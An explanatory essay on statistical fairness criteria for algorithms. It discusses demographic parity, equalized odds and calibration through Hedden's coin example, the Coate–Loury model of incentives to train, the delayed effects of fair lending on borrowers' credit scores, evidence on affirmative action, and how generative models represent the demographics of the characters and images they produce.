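The analogy supports equality between people better than equality between groups. Both children get to play with the toy, but under parity in Cole's pool, 80% of each group gets nothing. A rejected minority applicant does not share in the places that other minority applicants receive. The argument therefore needs another reason to care about groups, such as the value of a police force or legislature that includes people from the whole community.

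The case for equal selection rates is easier to make when people don't have to qualify for what they receive. An employer hiring surgeons would need a much stronger reason to equalize rates than a service recommending careers. Foulds and Pan describe a career counseling system, trained on social media data, that recommended computer science and management more often to boys, and nursing and homemaking more often to girls. Recommending a career to one person doesn't take a place from another, and a girl who dislikes programming can ignore the recommendation. Equal rates would do little harm here and may keep the system from discouraging girls who would have enjoyed the work.

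### Hedden's coins

Even if parity is a reasonable aim in some settings, Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a procedure can lack parity without being unfair in any respect. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

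| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Actual heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrongly predicted heads, among actual tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrongly predicted tails, among actual heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The algorithm violates parity and equalized odds even though the base rates are equal. Yet it does not use room membership, relies on exactly the right information, and predicts as accurately as possible. Hedden concludes that neither criterion is necessary for fairness. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and rules out all of them as necessary except calibration within groups, which requires that a score of 0.75 mean a 75% chance in both rooms.

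One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, and this one seems clear. But Hedden's conclusion is about whether predictions treat people unfairly because of their group. Hedden accepts that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness, and that society might reasonably respond to injustice by setting different cutoffs for different groups. The argument therefore does not rule out parity as a policy for decisions.

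Hedden also acknowledges that the rooms are unlike races or sexes, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there doesn't affect anyone's coin. Someone who supports parity as a remedy for past injustice would have no reason to want it for the rooms.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022), which they summarized for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system but think they may be for many systems in common use. Hedden's label describes one person's own coin, whereas a lender usually judges an applicant by how similar people behaved. This difference matters because an applicant can fairly object to being penalized for other people's defaults. But it doesn't support parity in particular, and seems to support equalized odds at least as well.

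Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that helps explain when each criterion applies. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. If nothing about the applicants justifies unequal treatment, the principle requires parity. If their future success justifies it, people who would succeed should have equal chances whatever their group, as under equalized odds. The principle has the same form as conditional parity, and it also leaves open which differences count as a justification.

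### Incentives to acquire skills

These arguments take people's abilities as fixed, but a selection rule can change them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury studied this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers decide whether to train for a better job, and employers see only an imperfect test of whether they did. A worker's expected gain from training, before its cost, is

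value of the job × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the chance of getting the job with training and FPR the chance without it. A worker trains if this gain exceeds the cost.

A simple version shows how two groups with equal ability can end up in different positions. The job is worth 1, and the cost of training varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the workers in each group. Trained workers clearly pass the test 40% of the time, untrained workers clearly fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An untrained hire costs the employer three times what a trained one brings in, so the employer hires only people who are at least 75% likely to have trained.

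If employers expect 80% of group A to train, a member with an unclear result has a 92% chance of having trained, and they hire that person. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, so 80% of the group trains. If employers expect only 40% of group B to train, a member with an unclear result has a 67% chance of having trained, and they reject that person. Training then raises a worker's chance only from 0% to 40%, so 40% of the group trains. The employers' expectations are correct for both groups, but only because their hiring decisions lead each group to train at the expected rate.

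Suppose the law now requires employers to hire the same share of each group. What happens depends on how large group B is:

| | A, no rule | B, no rule | B under parity, half of applicants | B under parity, a tenth of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
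| Share hired | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |

If B makes up half of the applicants, hiring many B applicants who clearly failed would be very expensive. Employers instead hire fewer people from A at first and start hiring people from B whose results are unclear. Training becomes worthwhile for people in B, and as workers and employers adjust in turn, both groups reach 80%. The law could then lapse without the gap returning.

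If B is only a tenth of the applicants, employers do better to keep hiring 84% of A and match that rate in B by accepting most of the B applicants who clearly fail. Members of B can then usually get the job without training, so fewer of them train. Coate and Loury called this kind of outcome patronizing. It confirms the stereotype, and group B would lose its jobs if the law lapsed.

Lowering a standard can therefore strengthen the incentive to train, if it lets in mainly trained workers whom employers had been rejecting, or weaken it, if it lets in mainly untrained ones. In this example, a rule of equal opportunity among trained workers would bring B to 80% even if the group were small, because employers could comply by accepting unclear results. But a regulator would have to know which rejected applicants had trained.

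### Loans that help and loans that harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to the people a lender approves. A borrower who repays gains credit score, and one who defaults loses more. In their example, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. With a probability p of repaying, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

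which is positive only if p is above two thirds.

As a lender approves more of a group, starting with the applicants most likely to repay, the group's average score rises until the last person approved has a two-thirds chance of repaying. Each further loan lowers the average, and eventually the group is worse off than if nobody had borrowed. For the minority in Cole's pool, the average peaks at an approval rate of about 4%, and the group starts to lose overall at about 10%.

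Parity can help or harm the group depending on where it puts the approval rate. The table compares two lenders in the pool, both maximizing profit and with no limit on the number of loans:

| Lender's loss on a default | Minority approved, no rule | Minority approved, parity | Repay, among minority approved under parity | Average score change per minority borrower under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
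| 4 times the profit on a good loan | 0.7% | 4.5% | 73% | +15 points |
| 2 times the profit on a good loan | 4.0% | 16.8% | 61% | −13 points |

Suppose one lender is so cautious that it turns away minority applicants who would probably benefit from a loan. Requiring demographic parity corrects this. Suppose another lender already lends up to the point where the minority group gains most. Under parity, it has to make additional loans that leave the average minority borrower with a lower credit score, although an auditor who looked only at approval rates would see a large improvement.

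These results depend on the lender's estimates being right. If its records understate how often minority borrowers repay, it approves too few of them, and parity is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues found that such measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness criteria help. Their model also covers only one round of lending and measures the effect on borrowers only by their credit scores. A loan that pays for a car to get to work may be worth having even if it lowers the borrower's expected score.

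### Evidence on lasting effects

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen looked for a way to avoid permanent preferences. In their model, parity applies to entry-level hiring, and firms then promote on performance alone. Workers still gain from acquiring skills because they need them for later jobs. Under certain market conditions, the disadvantaged group's reputation improves until the rule is no longer necessary. This suggests that parity is safer at the start of a career than at the end, though the result depends on the model's assumptions, as Coate and Loury's does.

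Evidence from real workplaces is somewhat encouraging. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) examines American workplaces that had to follow affirmative action rules once they became federal contractors. The Black share of their employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points over five years, and it kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants. The rules required goals and recruitment efforts rather than equal selection rates, so employers did not face the pressure that produces the patronizing outcome.

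Zachary Bleemer's *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022) uses the end of racial preferences at the University of California to test whether preferences harm the people they select. After the change, Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants moved to less selective colleges, fewer of them earned degrees, and their later wages fell, mainly among Hispanic applicants. If preferences had been placing students where they could not cope, ending them should have raised graduation rates. University places thus seem to have been more like the first lender's loans than the second's, at least at the level of preference California had used.

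Neither study tested exact parity, which could require a much larger change. Leaving a gap alone also has consequences over time. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) cites research in which people absorbed the biases of AI systems and small errors grew through repeated interaction. This is a reason to keep measuring selection rates even where parity is not the target.

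### Characters with no applicants

Demographic parity compares selection rates between groups of applicants, but a program that writes stories or draws pictures has no applicants to select from. If a user asks for a chief executive in the United States without specifying sex or race, the program has to make up a person, so group membership appears only in the result.

*Who Should Be Generated?*, an August 2026 paper, tested six leading language models by asking each one 30 times for a character who is a chief executive. Between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the population, so the models greatly over-represent women by either standard. But a model that produced 40% women would over-represent them relative to chief executives and under-represent them relative to the population, and demographic parity doesn't specify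 which standard to use.

One could adapt parity by requiring that a character's sex not depend on the character's job. That would rule out a program that made its executives men and its nurses women. But a program that made 90% of the characters in every job women would pass, because independence doesn't require any particular ratio of women to men.

The paper sets out four choices that anyone who wants a target has to defend: what they are assessing and for what use, whose representation matters, how much weight each person gets, and which data to use. For ordinary requests, the paper counts all residents of the named country equally, so the target for every job is the population's mix. It rejects the current workforce's mix as a default because that mix partly reflects discrimination and unequal access to training, but a user simulating today's workforce would have a good reason to choose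 it.

Giving each category an equal share makes the result depend on how one draws the categories, so it is less neutral than it may look. With four religious categories, each receives 25%. If someone splits one of them into two denominations, each of the five categories receives 20%, and the believers in the divided category now receive 40% in total, although the population has not changed.

The choice of target matters a great deal. One study compared the race, religion and sexual orientation of 51,840 model-generated characters, across 12 places and six jobs, with the local population. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the models scored between 0.508 and 0.606, while chance alone would have produced about 0.03. Replacing the population target with equal categories moved the score for a typical combination of place, job and attribute up or down by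 roughly 0.3.

For these comparisons, the researchers told the models to give each character a race, religion and sexual orientation, so the scores may not describe what models write without that instruction. A model's characters could also match the population's demographics exactly and still have stereotyped personalities.

Image generators raise the same problem. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after the model had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. A mix of people that suits a request for "a doctor" can make a picture of a particular army in 1943 inaccurate.
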